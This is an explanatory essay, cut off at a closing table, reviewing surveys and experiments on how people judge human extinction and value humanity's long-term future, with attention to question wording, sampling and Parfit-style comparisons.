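# What surveys show about how much people care about humanity's long-term future and human control over AI

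## What would surveys have to show for these preferences to count?

Psychologists, economists and polling firms ask people how they regard events such as human extinction and how much they care about those who will live after them. Pollsters also ask whether humans should keep control over artificial intelligence (AI). Human control here means that people keep the power to direct, correct and stop AI systems and to make important decisions, though pollsters use the phrase loosely.

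Moral philosophy offers one use for the survey answers. According to the desire-fulfillment theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) counts it among the leading theories of well-being, with especially deep roots in economics. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote that in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". On the standard version, a desire is fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, even if the person feels no satisfaction. Preference-based individualism extends this to whole outcomes, holding that an outcome is good or bad only through how far it satisfies the preferences of individual people, so a species has no claim of its own because it has no preferences.

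If humanity died out painlessly in three hundred years, nobody alive today would lose a day of life. On the individualist view, extinction could still be bad for people alive today if they want humanity to continue, and how bad would depend on how many want it and how much. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) compares two other grounds for valuing humanity's survival, that more happy lives would be lived and that humanity has value in itself. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen) takes seriously even the case that extinction would be desirable, given how humans treat animals. A survey showing that nobody cared whether humanity continued would almost completely change an individualist's assessment of extinction, but it would not affect these other arguments.

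The point has come up in an argument about how fast to build AI. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) calculates when launching AI far beyond human ability would best serve people now alive, measured mainly by how long and how well they could expect to live. Bostrom allowed for people's love of their children and of their parents, which he thought roughly cancel out, but he left out any wish that humanity should continue. In the discussion that followed, one reader wrote that people's concern for humanity's future is "really quite strong". Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, asked how anyone would test that. He thought nearly every available measure counted against it, such as how people save, how few children they have and what they argue about in politics. He granted that people have some concern, but said that to matter in this argument it would have to override concerns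 such as whether they will develop Alzheimer's or whether their parents will die. If it isn't that strong, counting people's preferences gives much the same answer as counting their welfare.

Barnett's evidence from behaviour is weaker than he suggests. People who think their savings won't affect whether humanity survives have no reason to save for that purpose, however much they care, and people have small families for many reasons. Survey researchers can at least ask people to choose as if their answers would decide the outcome. But their surveys would have to establish much more than surveys usually do.

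### Number, intensity, reasons and duration

The number of people who hold a preference is the easy part, and it is what polls report.

Intensity is how strongly people hold a preference, and the best sign of it is what they would give up to satisfy that preference. Heathwood reports that most or all desire theorists agree that the stronger a desire is, the more its fulfilment benefits the person. A minority's preference can therefore outweigh a majority's. If eighty people have a preference of strength 1 and twenty have an opposing preference of strength 10, the totals are 80 and 200. (Economists have long doubted that anyone can put different people's preferences on one scale, but an individualist cannot add them up without some such comparison.) Intensity also matters when one person's preferences conflict, which is the point of Barnett's remark about Alzheimer's.

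Surveys would also have to show why people hold these preferences. A final preference is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something because of what it leads to. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. Desire theorists therefore usually count only final preferences. Someone who wants humans in charge of AI only because she fears for her job has an instrumental preference, which she would lose if her income were guaranteed. Her wish for a secure income still counts, but adding her answer about AI would count that wish twice.

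One person can have both kinds of preference. Scheffler (2024) argues that it matters to us in its own right that other people will go on living after we die, and also that many other things matter to us only because we are confident they will. This second reason differs slightly from the skier's, because humanity's future isn't a means to finishing one's life's work, but the work might seem pointless without it. Scheffler argues from reflection on what "most of us" take for granted, so surveys would still need to measure whether most people feel this way.

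It is hard to measure how much people value humanity's survival for its own sake. Environmental economists had the same problem with *existence value*, the value people place on a landscape or species apart from any use they make of it. They would ask what a person would pay to preserve a place "even if you would never use it". Aldred, in *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, points out that respondents then have to work out how much value is left once use is excluded, and that there are obvious psychological reasons to doubt their answers. Respondents would have to do the same if asked about humanity's survival "apart from any effect on you or your family".

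How long a preference lasts matters for two reasons. If a person's answer changes at random from one month to the next, the answer is poor evidence that she has a preference at all. People also really change their minds, and then someone has to decide which preference counts. Heathwood imagines someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but comes to dread it as the day approaches; plausibly, the present aversion takes priority. Desire theorists agree less about whether a long-held desire weighs more than a recent one. Some versions of desire theory exclude desires about the future, or other-regarding preferences (those about things outside one's own life, such as what happens to humanity after one's death).

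Two polls can produce the same headline figure even when the preferences behind it are very different. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people in each of two countries how important it is to them that humanity still exists in a thousand years, and 80% in both answer "very important". In the first country, those 800 people would each give up a month's pay every year to secure it, would want it even if nobody they loved could be affected, and give the same answer a year later. In the second, the 800 would give up nothing and were thinking of their own children's safety. A year later, 200 of them have changed their answer, but the 200 people who had not answered "very important" now do, so the result is still 80%. An individualist would give humanity's survival great weight in the first country and very little in the second.

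### Expecting, judging and wanting

Even the head count is useful only if respondents were asked about a preference. They make a prediction when they answer "Will AI slip out of human control this century?" and a moral judgement when they answer "Would that be morally wrong?" They state a preference when they answer "Do you want it not to happen, and what would you give up to stop it?", and only this kind of answer bears directly on the individualist's sum.

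People can combine views about how likely human extinction is, how bad it would be, and whether they want it to happen in any way. One person may think extinction is certain in the long run and badly want it not to happen. Another may sincerely judge it terrible, as she judges the fall of an ancient city, without it affecting anything she wants. A third may believe humanity deserves to end because of what it does to animals, but still hope it survives because he is fond of it. Questions about worry are especially hard to interpret, because people worry more when they come to think an event is more likely, even if they care about it no more than before.

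Researchers also blur the difference between moral judgements and preferences. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, start from the claim that experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) showed that most people "do not want" humanity to go extinct relatively soon, but those experiments mostly asked how bad extinction would be. Barnett cites the same experiments for nearly the opposite purpose, because participants, when asked without further explanation, did not find extinction "uniquely bad" compared with a lesser catastrophe. That is a moral judgement, and someone who doesn't find extinction uniquely bad could still want humanity to survive more than almost anything else. Judgements are some evidence of preferences, since people who call an event terrible presumably would rather it did not happen, but they are little evidence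 of how strong those preferences are.

### How researchers collect the answers

The first consideration is who answers the survey. A probability panel is drawn at random from the population, usually by picking addresses from a near-complete list and inviting the residents. Volunteer samples come from online pools whose members signed up themselves, often for small payments. They are cheap and quick to recruit, and most psychology experiments use them. Researchers can reweight a volunteer sample to match the census on age, sex and education, but not on traits they did not measure, which could well include an interest in the far future. Probability panels have the same problem to a lesser degree, since many people decline the invitation.

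The margin of error covers only the error due to chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives a particular answer, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Intervals calculated this way contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 samples. If 80% give that answer, the margin is 2.5 percentage points either way for 1,000 people and nearly 8 points for a subgroup of 100. A badly worded question can shift a result by far more than that, and a larger sample does not fix the problem. The formula is not strictly justified for samples of volunteers, though pollsters often report a margin for them anyway.

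Survey questions mainly take two forms, rating scales and forced choices. On a rating scale, respondents might mark how important something is from 1 to 7. They can give a 7 to humanity's survival, cheaper petrol and better schools alike, so a high rating is weak evidence of how strongly they care. A forced choice makes respondents pick one thing over another, which comes closer to measuring what they would give up. However, the result depends on the alternatives offered, and people with no opinion still have to pick something.

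Randomised wording experiments test how much a question's wording affects the answers. The researcher randomly splits the sample in half, gives each half a different version of the question, and compares the results. Because the split is random, a large enough gap must come from the wording. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the gap has to be about 6 percentage points. In a volunteer sample, the method can still show that the wording affected those volunteers. It is also the best way to isolate people's reasons. If both groups read about the same extinction but only one is told that nobody suffers, the difference in their answers shows how much the suffering mattered.

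### Answers with no view behind them, and answers that cost nothing

Some people who answer a question had no view before the interviewer asked it. Survey researchers call an answer made up on the spot a *non-attitude*. The classic evidence comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which used interviews that asked the same American voters the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, about thirteen in twenty people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance. Thirteen is the number to expect if six of the twenty had fixed views and the other fourteen picked a side at random each time, since about seven of those fourteen would match by chance.

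Converse thought something close to this was going on. A person's first answer predicted their third just as well as their second answer did. If people were gradually changing their opinions, the second answer should have been the better predictor. The result makes sense if some people never change their answer and the rest answer at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, and he allowed for a small group who had really changed sides.

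A badly worded question could also make answers change from one interview to the next, so Converse looked at people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers on that topic were much more stable, which suggests that the changes came from respondents' lack of real opinions rather than from the question. Answers also tended to be less stable on subjects remote from people's lives, such as foreign policy, than on closer ones, such as jobs. Humanity's condition in a thousand years is more remote than either. But answers from people without real opinions don't always look random. If one answer is clearly the respectable one, people who have never thought about the matter may all choose it, and choose it again the next year.

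*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they actually pay or do when the choice is real. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) defines it for prices as the difference between hypothetical and real willingness to pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to measure hypothetical and real amounts. The median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very large, the highest being 25. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstated amounts by about a factor of two.

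The bias also grew with the sum. Murphy and colleagues estimated that people who say they would pay $10 would pay roughly that much, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half of it. Asking people to make a choice produced less exaggeration than asking an open question about price, which is another reason to prefer choice formats. Weaker evidence suggested that people exaggerate more about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. Humanity's survival is about as public as a good can be. Nobody has ever sold it, so there are no real payments to compare with the stated ones, and any correction has to come from studies of things people can buy, such as hunting permits and pints of strawberries.

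## How bad do people think human extinction would be?

Most people in these surveys said human extinction would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether it would be "bad" or "not bad", and 143 (78%) chose "bad". In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. Across their three samples, 66% to 70% said bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 6.5% to 9% said good.

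These surveys used small samples of volunteers. Coleman and colleagues had usable answers from 185 Americans in July 2022 and another 251 in March 2024, all from Prolific, an online pool of paid volunteers. The Chinese sample, from February 2023, came from a similar supplier called Lucid. Of its 202 people, 59 failed an attention check (a question planted to catch people who aren't reading), which left 143. Even if those 143 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points, so the close match between the two countries could be partly luck.

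### What the middle option changes

In Coleman's two American samples combined, 67% called extinction "bad", 11 points below Schubert's figure. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in samples of this size. The likely explanation is that Coleman offered a middle option and Schubert did not. Logically, people who think extinction is neither good nor bad could have answered "not bad" in Schubert's survey. But "not bad" is mild praise in everyday English, and people with no strong feeling may hesitate to say it about the end of humanity. About 26% of Coleman's Americans chose "neither". If two in five of them would have picked "bad" without the middle option, that would account for the whole gap.

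Coleman's 2024 survey offers some support for this. Right after the three-way question, the same 251 people rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"). About 74% rated it 5 or more, although only 66% had just called extinction bad. So at least 19 of the 85 people who had said "good" or "neither" gave it a 5 or more. The rating question's wording pushes people towards "bad", since it asks "how bad" and has no number for "good", but a fair number of the neutrals evidently lean that way.

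The middle option probably explains most of the gap, but this is a guess from comparing separate studies. The surveys took place in different years, and other differences in wording may have mattered. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomly offering the middle option to some people and not others.

For an individualist, the 67% is the safer number. The 78% includes people who would rather not have taken a side, and any preference they have is presumably weak. Nor does answering "neither" necessarily mean that someone is indifferent to humanity's survival. Some of these respondents may have thought about extinction and not mind it, but others may see large goods and large evils that cancel out, or may never have considered the question.

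The average ratings were high and nearly identical, at 5.61 out of 7 in Schubert's sample and 5.56 in Coleman's. Answers in Schubert's sample varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.11. The largest possible with that average is about 2.5, so many participants must have answered at or near the two ends of the scale. Schubert's participants felt more strongly that extinction needs to be prevented (6.01), which is closer to a preference than a judgement of badness. People can rate something highly without giving anything else up, and Coleman's participants ranked preventing extinction below improving healthcare and reducing poverty.

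The ratings also depend on what people pictured. Most of Coleman's participants assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, and they were split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual. They thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad. So when people call extinction "bad", they are judging billions of terrible deaths, possibly including their own and their children's, as well as the end of the species. Anyone who used these ratings to measure concern for humanity's future would also be counting people's fear of dying.

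### Who answers "good" or "neither"?

Twenty-nine American and 13 Chinese respondents said human extinction would be good, but some of them may have answered carelessly. If one respondent in ten had clicked at random, about 3% of the sample would have chosen "good" by chance alone. The attention checks will have removed many careless respondents, but not necessarily all.

So far, researchers have only clues about the rest. *The End of the World* describes an Oregon Research Institute project that began in 2025 and aims to survey nationally representative samples, partly because some people may be indifferent to extinction or even positive about it.

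In Schubert's first survey, participants who expected a better future for humanity, if it survived, also tended to judge extinction to be worse. The correlation was 0.51, which is strong for two survey questions. Generally optimistic people also tended to judge extinction worse (0.32), as did people who thought that the world improves when a happy person comes into existence (0.22). Some people may therefore be indifferent to extinction because they expect the coming centuries to be miserable, and have nothing against humanity continuing in better circumstances. It is also possible that people who already dislike humanity describe its future in gloomy terms.

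Others may object to humanity on moral grounds, for example because humans cause so much suffering to other animals. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May concludes that extinction could make the world better off for this reason and "yet would be a tragedy". A respondent who agreed with him could reasonably answer Coleman's question with either "good" or "bad".

Religious belief may also matter. In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) gave people an article predicting the end of humanity. Those who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the prediction less than those who didn't, perhaps because people who expect their souls to live on have less to fear from humanity's end. In three further studies, though, thoughts of symbolic immortality (roughly, living on through what one leaves behind) made the believers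 more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. These studies measured how readily people accepted a prediction, not how bad they thought the end of humanity would be.

### People who expect the world to end soon

Some religious believers look forward to the end of the world, so they may be the people answering "good". Billet, White and colleagues (2026, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*) used six pilot studies to develop a questionnaire on beliefs about the end of the world, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. The sample included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The questionnaire covered how soon the end would come, whether humans would cause it, whether a divine force would, how much personal influence the respondent had over it, and whether it would ultimately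 be good or bad.

Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Other surveys have found much lower figures. ChurchLeaders' *Most Don't Expect Doomsday Any Time Soon* reports that 11% of 1,600 people agreed with almost the same statement in a survey by LifeWay Research, a Christian organisation. In Britain, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults how likely "a human extinction event" was in their lifetime, and only 9% thought it likely. Even those answers do not seem firmly held, because when the same people estimated how long humans would take to die out, just 3% said less than 100 years.

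Billet and colleagues' recruitment method may explain part of the difference. They wanted religious variety, so their sample could easily overrepresent small religious groups with strong beliefs about the end times. The 28.9% is therefore a shaky estimate for the whole country.

The wording matters even more here, because "the end of the world" need not mean extinction. Billet told DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people mean the extinction of humanity, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia, and others the destruction of the Earth itself. What people mean affects whether they dread the end or welcome it. Someone who expects God to restore the Earth for the righteous, for example, is looking forward to a future with people in it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that evangelical Protestants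 and Muslims tended to see the end more positively, as a necessary step towards a better state, while nonreligious participants did not see it positively.

So these believers probably aren't the people who approve of extinction in Coleman's surveys. In the 2024 survey, the question specified that no human being would ever live again, which rules out a restored humanity on Earth. (Some respondents could still have been thinking of heaven.)

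Billet has also argued that people who expect the end soon care about the future, saying in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that "they care deeply". He points out that they rated global risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action against them, while people who expected a divine force to bring about the end were less supportive. The extreme actions were spending 10% of the country's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. Support for these actions is an odd measure of caring. People who viewed the end positively also supported them more, which puzzled the researchers. But a person who would be glad to see the present order go might well support overthrowing it for that reason alone.

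People may not fully believe their own predictions either. In a worldwide Ipsos poll from May 2012, one person in seven said the end of the world was near, and 8% said it would come that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Practical Ethics' *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) points out that few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they expected never to repay. The post suggests that some people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them. Such surveys are weak evidence of what people expect, and even weaker evidence of what they want.

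### Parfit's two differences

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared human extinction with a lesser disaster by imagining three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought that going from 99% dead to everyone dead was a greater loss than going from peace to 99% dead, because only extinction would end humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree. Schubert (2019) explained in a blog post that his team ran its experiments because philosophers often cited this prediction but no one had tested it.

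Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace" in Parfit's outcomes with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of people rather than 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. A participant finds extinction *uniquely bad* if they judge the step from 80% dead to 100% dead as worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead.

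Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let *D* be the badness of killing 1% of the world's population, and let *F* be the badness of losing humanity's future. Suppose that every death counts equally and that humanity is sure to recover if 20% survive. Then the lesser catastrophe has a badness of 80*D*, and extinction adds a further 20*D* + *F*. Extinction is uniquely bad if

20*D* + *F* > 80*D*, or *F* > 60*D*.

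So to answer that extinction is uniquely bad, participants have to think that losing the future is worse than killing 60% of everyone alive, nearly five billion people. Someone who thought it as bad as killing four billion would correctly answer that extinction is not uniquely bad, even though they care enormously about humanity's future. With Parfit's original 99%, losing the future would have to be worse than killing 98% of everyone alive.

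The answer also depends on whether people expect humanity to recover. If the chance of recovery after the lesser catastrophe is *r*, that catastrophe carries a 1 − *r* chance of losing the future, and the condition becomes (2*r* − 1)*F* > 60*D*. With a 75% chance of recovery, losing the future would have to be more than 1.2 times as bad as killing everyone now alive. With a chance of 50% or less, nobody could find extinction uniquely bad by this calculation, however much they valued the future. Few participants will have worked this out. But a person who suspects that civilisation would never recover from losing four-fifths of its people has a good reason to think that the lesser catastrophe does more harm than going from there to extinction would add.

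### The five versions

The main experiment, Study 2a, had 1,251 British participants from Prolific. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five versions. The control version described the three outcomes and nothing else. The others changed it as follows:

- **Animals:** the catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers chose zebras because losing them would have little effect on humans.
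- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophes left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but killed nobody.
- **Salience:** the outcomes were the same as in the control version, but a short text told participants to remember the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover and have a long future even if many people died, but would have no future if everyone did.
- **Utopia:** humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, and would still do so after recovering from the catastrophe that killed 80%. If everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever.

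Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Only those who ranked no catastrophe best and the 100% catastrophe worst were then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. In the British control group, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking. As Parfit had predicted, most of them saw the greater difference between no catastrophe and 80%, while 50 (23%) found extinction uniquely bad.

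Study 2b repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share in each country who found extinction uniquely bad, first among people asked the key question and then among everyone assigned to that version.

| Version | UK, those asked | UK, everyone | US, those asked | US, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50/213) | 19% (50/257) | 19% (27/144) | 16% (27/164) |
| Animals | 44% (98/221) | 40% (98/246) | 35% (55/159) | 32% (55/172) |
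| Sterilisation | 47% (97/208) | 38% (97/252) | 29% (44/153) | 26% (44/167) |
| Salience | 50% (97/193) | 39% (97/248) | 39% (58/147) | 33% (58/177) |
| Utopia | 77% (165/215) | 67% (165/248) | 67% (105/157) | 60% (105/175) |

Schubert and colleagues reported the shares among those asked. The shares of everyone are a better guide to public opinion, because the ranking step dropped people who might think extinction no worse than near-extinction, or even preferable to it. They also allow a fairer comparison between versions, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the wording could affect who gave the expected ranking. In Britain, 78% gave it in the salience version and 83% in the control. Counting everyone changes the British salience result from an even split to 39%. The utopia result remains a clear majority.

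These lower figures count everyone who gave another ranking as not finding extinction uniquely bad. That will be wrong for a few of them. Someone who thinks the planet is overcrowded, for example, might rank the 80% catastrophe best and extinction worst, and so see extinction as the bigger step. But counting these people differently would not reverse the effect of the reminder. Even if everyone dropped from the British control group would have found extinction uniquely bad, and no one dropped from the salience group would have, the shares would be 37% and 39% respectively.

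The American results followed the same pattern at a lower level, except that the difference between the sterilisation version and the control narrowly missed statistical significance. In the sterilisation version, 29% of those asked found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 19% in the control (*p* = 0.059, where the usual standard is below 0.05). The same test applied to everyone in the two groups gives a *p* of about 0.04. Because significance depends on which people are counted, the result is weak evidence either way. Removing the deaths probably had some effect on Americans, but less than it had on the British.

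### Why most people do not find extinction uniquely bad

The researchers designed the other versions to test two explanations. One is that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths, most of which would also occur in the lesser catastrophe. The animals and sterilisation versions were meant to weaken this feeling, and in Britain each roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

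Both versions also changed other things. People are used to thinking of zebras as a species to conserve, and many would barely count the death of an individual zebra. *D* in the arithmetic above is then close to zero, so even a mild wish to keep zebras in the world is enough to make their extinction uniquely bad. In the sterilisation version, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. That directly harms living people and happens only if everyone is sterile, so some participants may have had it in mind rather than the lost future. Even with no killing, most participants still thought the bigger step was from nobody sterile to 80%.

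The other explanation is that people overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. The salience version matters most here because it mostly reminded participants of something they already knew, that an extinct species has no future. If that reminder changes someone's answer, they probably hadn't been thinking about it. Schubert and colleagues go further and suggest that people might agree more often that extinction is uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully.

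Participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence that reflection leads people to this view, but the link was weak. The reported coefficients imply that each extra point on the test went with about 16% higher odds of holding that view in Britain and 23% in the United States. (The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.6 for Britain, which looks like a misprint for 1.16.) High scorers also differ from other people in many ways, including education, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen if everyone else thought harder.

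Another possibility is that the prompts led participants to their answers. The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, raised this in a forum comment while deciding whether to have the paper evaluated (it decided not to). It compared the utopia version to "leading the witness" and asked whether participants had been given any reasonable alternative way to look at the question. It granted that the result at least showed people weren't extremely resistant to the argument.

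A milder form of the same objection applies to the salience version, because participants were told which consideration to remember, and people who take paid surveys can usually tell what a researcher is hinting at. No matching version reminded them of the survivors' grief, or of what it would be like to live through the deaths of four in every five people. If such a reminder pushed the share below 23%, it would be hard to argue that the long-term reminder had revealed people's real view.

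The reminder could also have changed participants' factual beliefs, since they learned from it that recovery was possible after 80% of people had died. Anyone who had assumed that such a catastrophe would permanently end civilisation now had a reason to change their answer, even if they had already been thinking about the long term.

The reminder may also have left people unsure. In Britain, 97 of the 193 people asked found extinction uniquely bad after reading it, almost exactly half, as expected if they had all answered at random. Perhaps they started with an easy answer, that 80 is more than 20, and had no other once the reminder led them to drop it. This can't fully explain the American figure, since 39% is too far below half to be due to chance, but it could still be true of some participants.

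These results don't show that the control answers reflect people's views better than the other answers do. Comparing the badness of two differences is an unfamiliar task, and people given the control version seem to rely on the two percentages it supplies. A fifth to a quarter of people find extinction uniquely bad on one wording, and two-fifths to a half do so after being told to think about the future, so many of them probably had no settled opinion. Schubert concluded in the blog post that people's views on the matter "may be relatively unstable", partly because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them.

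On balance, the neglect explanation is believable for some people but not for most. Counting everyone, the reminder raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by about 20 percentage points in Britain and 16 in the United States. Even with the reminder, roughly three in five British participants and two in three Americans did not find it uniquely bad. Some may not think that future people add much value to the world. Schubert's first group of Americans rated whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and their average was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

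### Have the results held up?

The badness ratings have held up reasonably well. Coleman and colleagues found almost the same average several years later, though Caviola worked on both papers, so the check was not fully independent.

The two-differences test has been repeated less often, and apparently never by an independent team. Besides the American study, Schubert and colleagues ran five supplementary studies that they describe as supporting their findings, and they gave the control and utopia versions to 196 students at the University of Oxford. Among the students asked the key question, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version. The 37% overstates how much the students differed from the British public, because only 65 of the 99 students in the control group gave the expected ranking. As a share of the whole group, 24% found extinction uniquely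 bad, which is close to the public's 19%.

The researchers also gave the test to 71 people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. They recruited these people through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and related social media groups. Of the 28 who were asked without any prompt, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This is useful evidence that the test picks up a judgement that people sometimes act on, but poor evidence that the public would come to agree after more thought, because the researchers selected these people for already having reached that conclusion, and many had probably read the arguments that the test is based on.

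The utopia version produced the largest effect in every sample of the public, but it also changed the most details. It described a future that was both long and wonderful, guaranteed recovery from the lesser catastrophe, and mentioned the loss of all knowledge and culture only when describing extinction. The experiment can't show which of these changes mattered. Even so, 23% of British and 33% of American respondents still thought the deaths of 80% were the bigger step. They either put the immediate victims first on principle or didn't accept the scenario.

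Most participants in the utopia version judged that extinction would be uniquely bad if it prevented a utopia. This shows what many people would value in a future they believed in. It is much weaker evidence of how bad they think extinction would be in the future they expect, since the Americans in Schubert's first survey thought the future would be about as good as the present.

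## Do people value humanity's continuing beyond the welfare of the people in it?

People who hope humanity will survive may only want more people to have good lives, or they may also want humans to exist even if that added nothing to total happiness. Most surveys don't separate these wishes, because extinction would frustrate both. Schubert's utopia version didn't either, because it described a future that was both long and wonderful. Psychologists have come closer by asking how much future happy lives are worth, and by holding happiness fixed while changing how long humanity lasts.

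### Do more happy people make the world better?

Many philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person is morally neutral. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". If the public agreed, the loss of future happy lives would not count against a painless extinction, and anyone who objected to it would need another reason.

The public mostly seems to think that adding a happy person makes the world better. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in all, recruited from online pools of people who take surveys for small payments. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy overall, and rated how its value would change if one more person joined it. The scale ran from 1 ("much worse")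 to 7 ("much better"), with 4 meaning "equally good". Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. Another 369 Americans rated adding a happy person at 5.64 if the world was otherwise empty, but only 4.74 if it already held 10 billion people.

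These new people had the best life imaginable, and participants might have been less impressed by a more ordinary happy life. Schubert's first group, who were asked only about a happy person, were close to neutral on average. Still, many people evidently have some welfare-based reason to want humanity to go on, so their objection to extinction doesn't prove that they value humanity's continuing apart from people's welfare.

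Welfare can also be a reason to want humanity to end. In three of the experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked what share of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world at all. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness felt like torture, the average answer was about 75%. When both were mild and equally intense, the average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. In a pilot study, the same team asked 172 people when they would push a button to create a new world. Participants wanted, on average, roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. Creating a world is a greater responsibility than judging one, but answers that range from a bare majority to 100 to 1 don't suggest that people have a fixed ratio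 in mind.

People also differ from philosophers in how they add up welfare. On the *total* view, a population is better the more happiness it contains after subtracting suffering. On the *average* view, only the happiness per person matters. Caviola and colleagues found that people care about both. Because participants cared about the average, they even approved of adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than everyone else and so raised the average. Participants put more weight on the total when prompted to reflect.

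Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* for The Unjournal, praised the study's tests but thought some of its results seemed contradictory. People needed more happiness than suffering to approve of a whole world, yet they gave equal weight to adding one happy person and adding one unhappy person. He also warned that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. The exact ratings deserve little trust, but the broad finding that people value both total and average happiness matters for any test of whether they want humanity to last. A longer future usually contains more people, so someone who cares about total happiness has a reason to prefer it even if she doesn't value humanity's survival for its own sake. A good test therefore has to keep total and average happiness the same across the futures it compares.

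### A long, small humanity or a short, large one

Coleman and colleagues designed such a test. They compared a humanity of 1 million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with one of 1 billion people at a time lasting 300 years. The two contain the same amount of human life:

1,000,000 people × 300,000 years = 300 billion person-years

1,000,000,000 people × 300 years = 300 billion person-years

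People preferred a future with a smaller humanity that lasts longer to one with a larger humanity that ends sooner. If everyone lived to 75, a total of four billion people would live in each future. They would be equally happy, so total and average welfare would be the same in both, and anyone who cared only about welfare should have had no preference. Coleman and colleagues concluded that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the welfare of its members.

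The only source for this result so far is a short conference abstract, which does not give the sample size, the exact wording, how many people chose the longer option or how strongly they preferred it. The team does not appear to have published a full paper.

Even if a large majority chose the longer humanity, that would be weak evidence of how strongly they preferred it. Welfare is equal in both cases, so even someone with a slight preference for a long human history would choose it. A better survey would increase the short humanity's population until people switched. If they switched at 1.1 billion people at a time, length would hardly matter to them. If they still chose the long humanity when the short one had 10 billion people at a time, they would be giving up nine-tenths of the happy life they could have chosen.

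Another, simpler explanation for the result is that people may prefer a population of a million to one of a billion. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between two civilisations that would both last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. Everyone in both had the same level of happiness. Some participants compared civilisations of happy people and others compared civilisations of unhappy people. All of them later compared civilisations whose members had neutral lives. In the table, ratings above 4 favour the larger civilisation and those below 4 favour the smaller.

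| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
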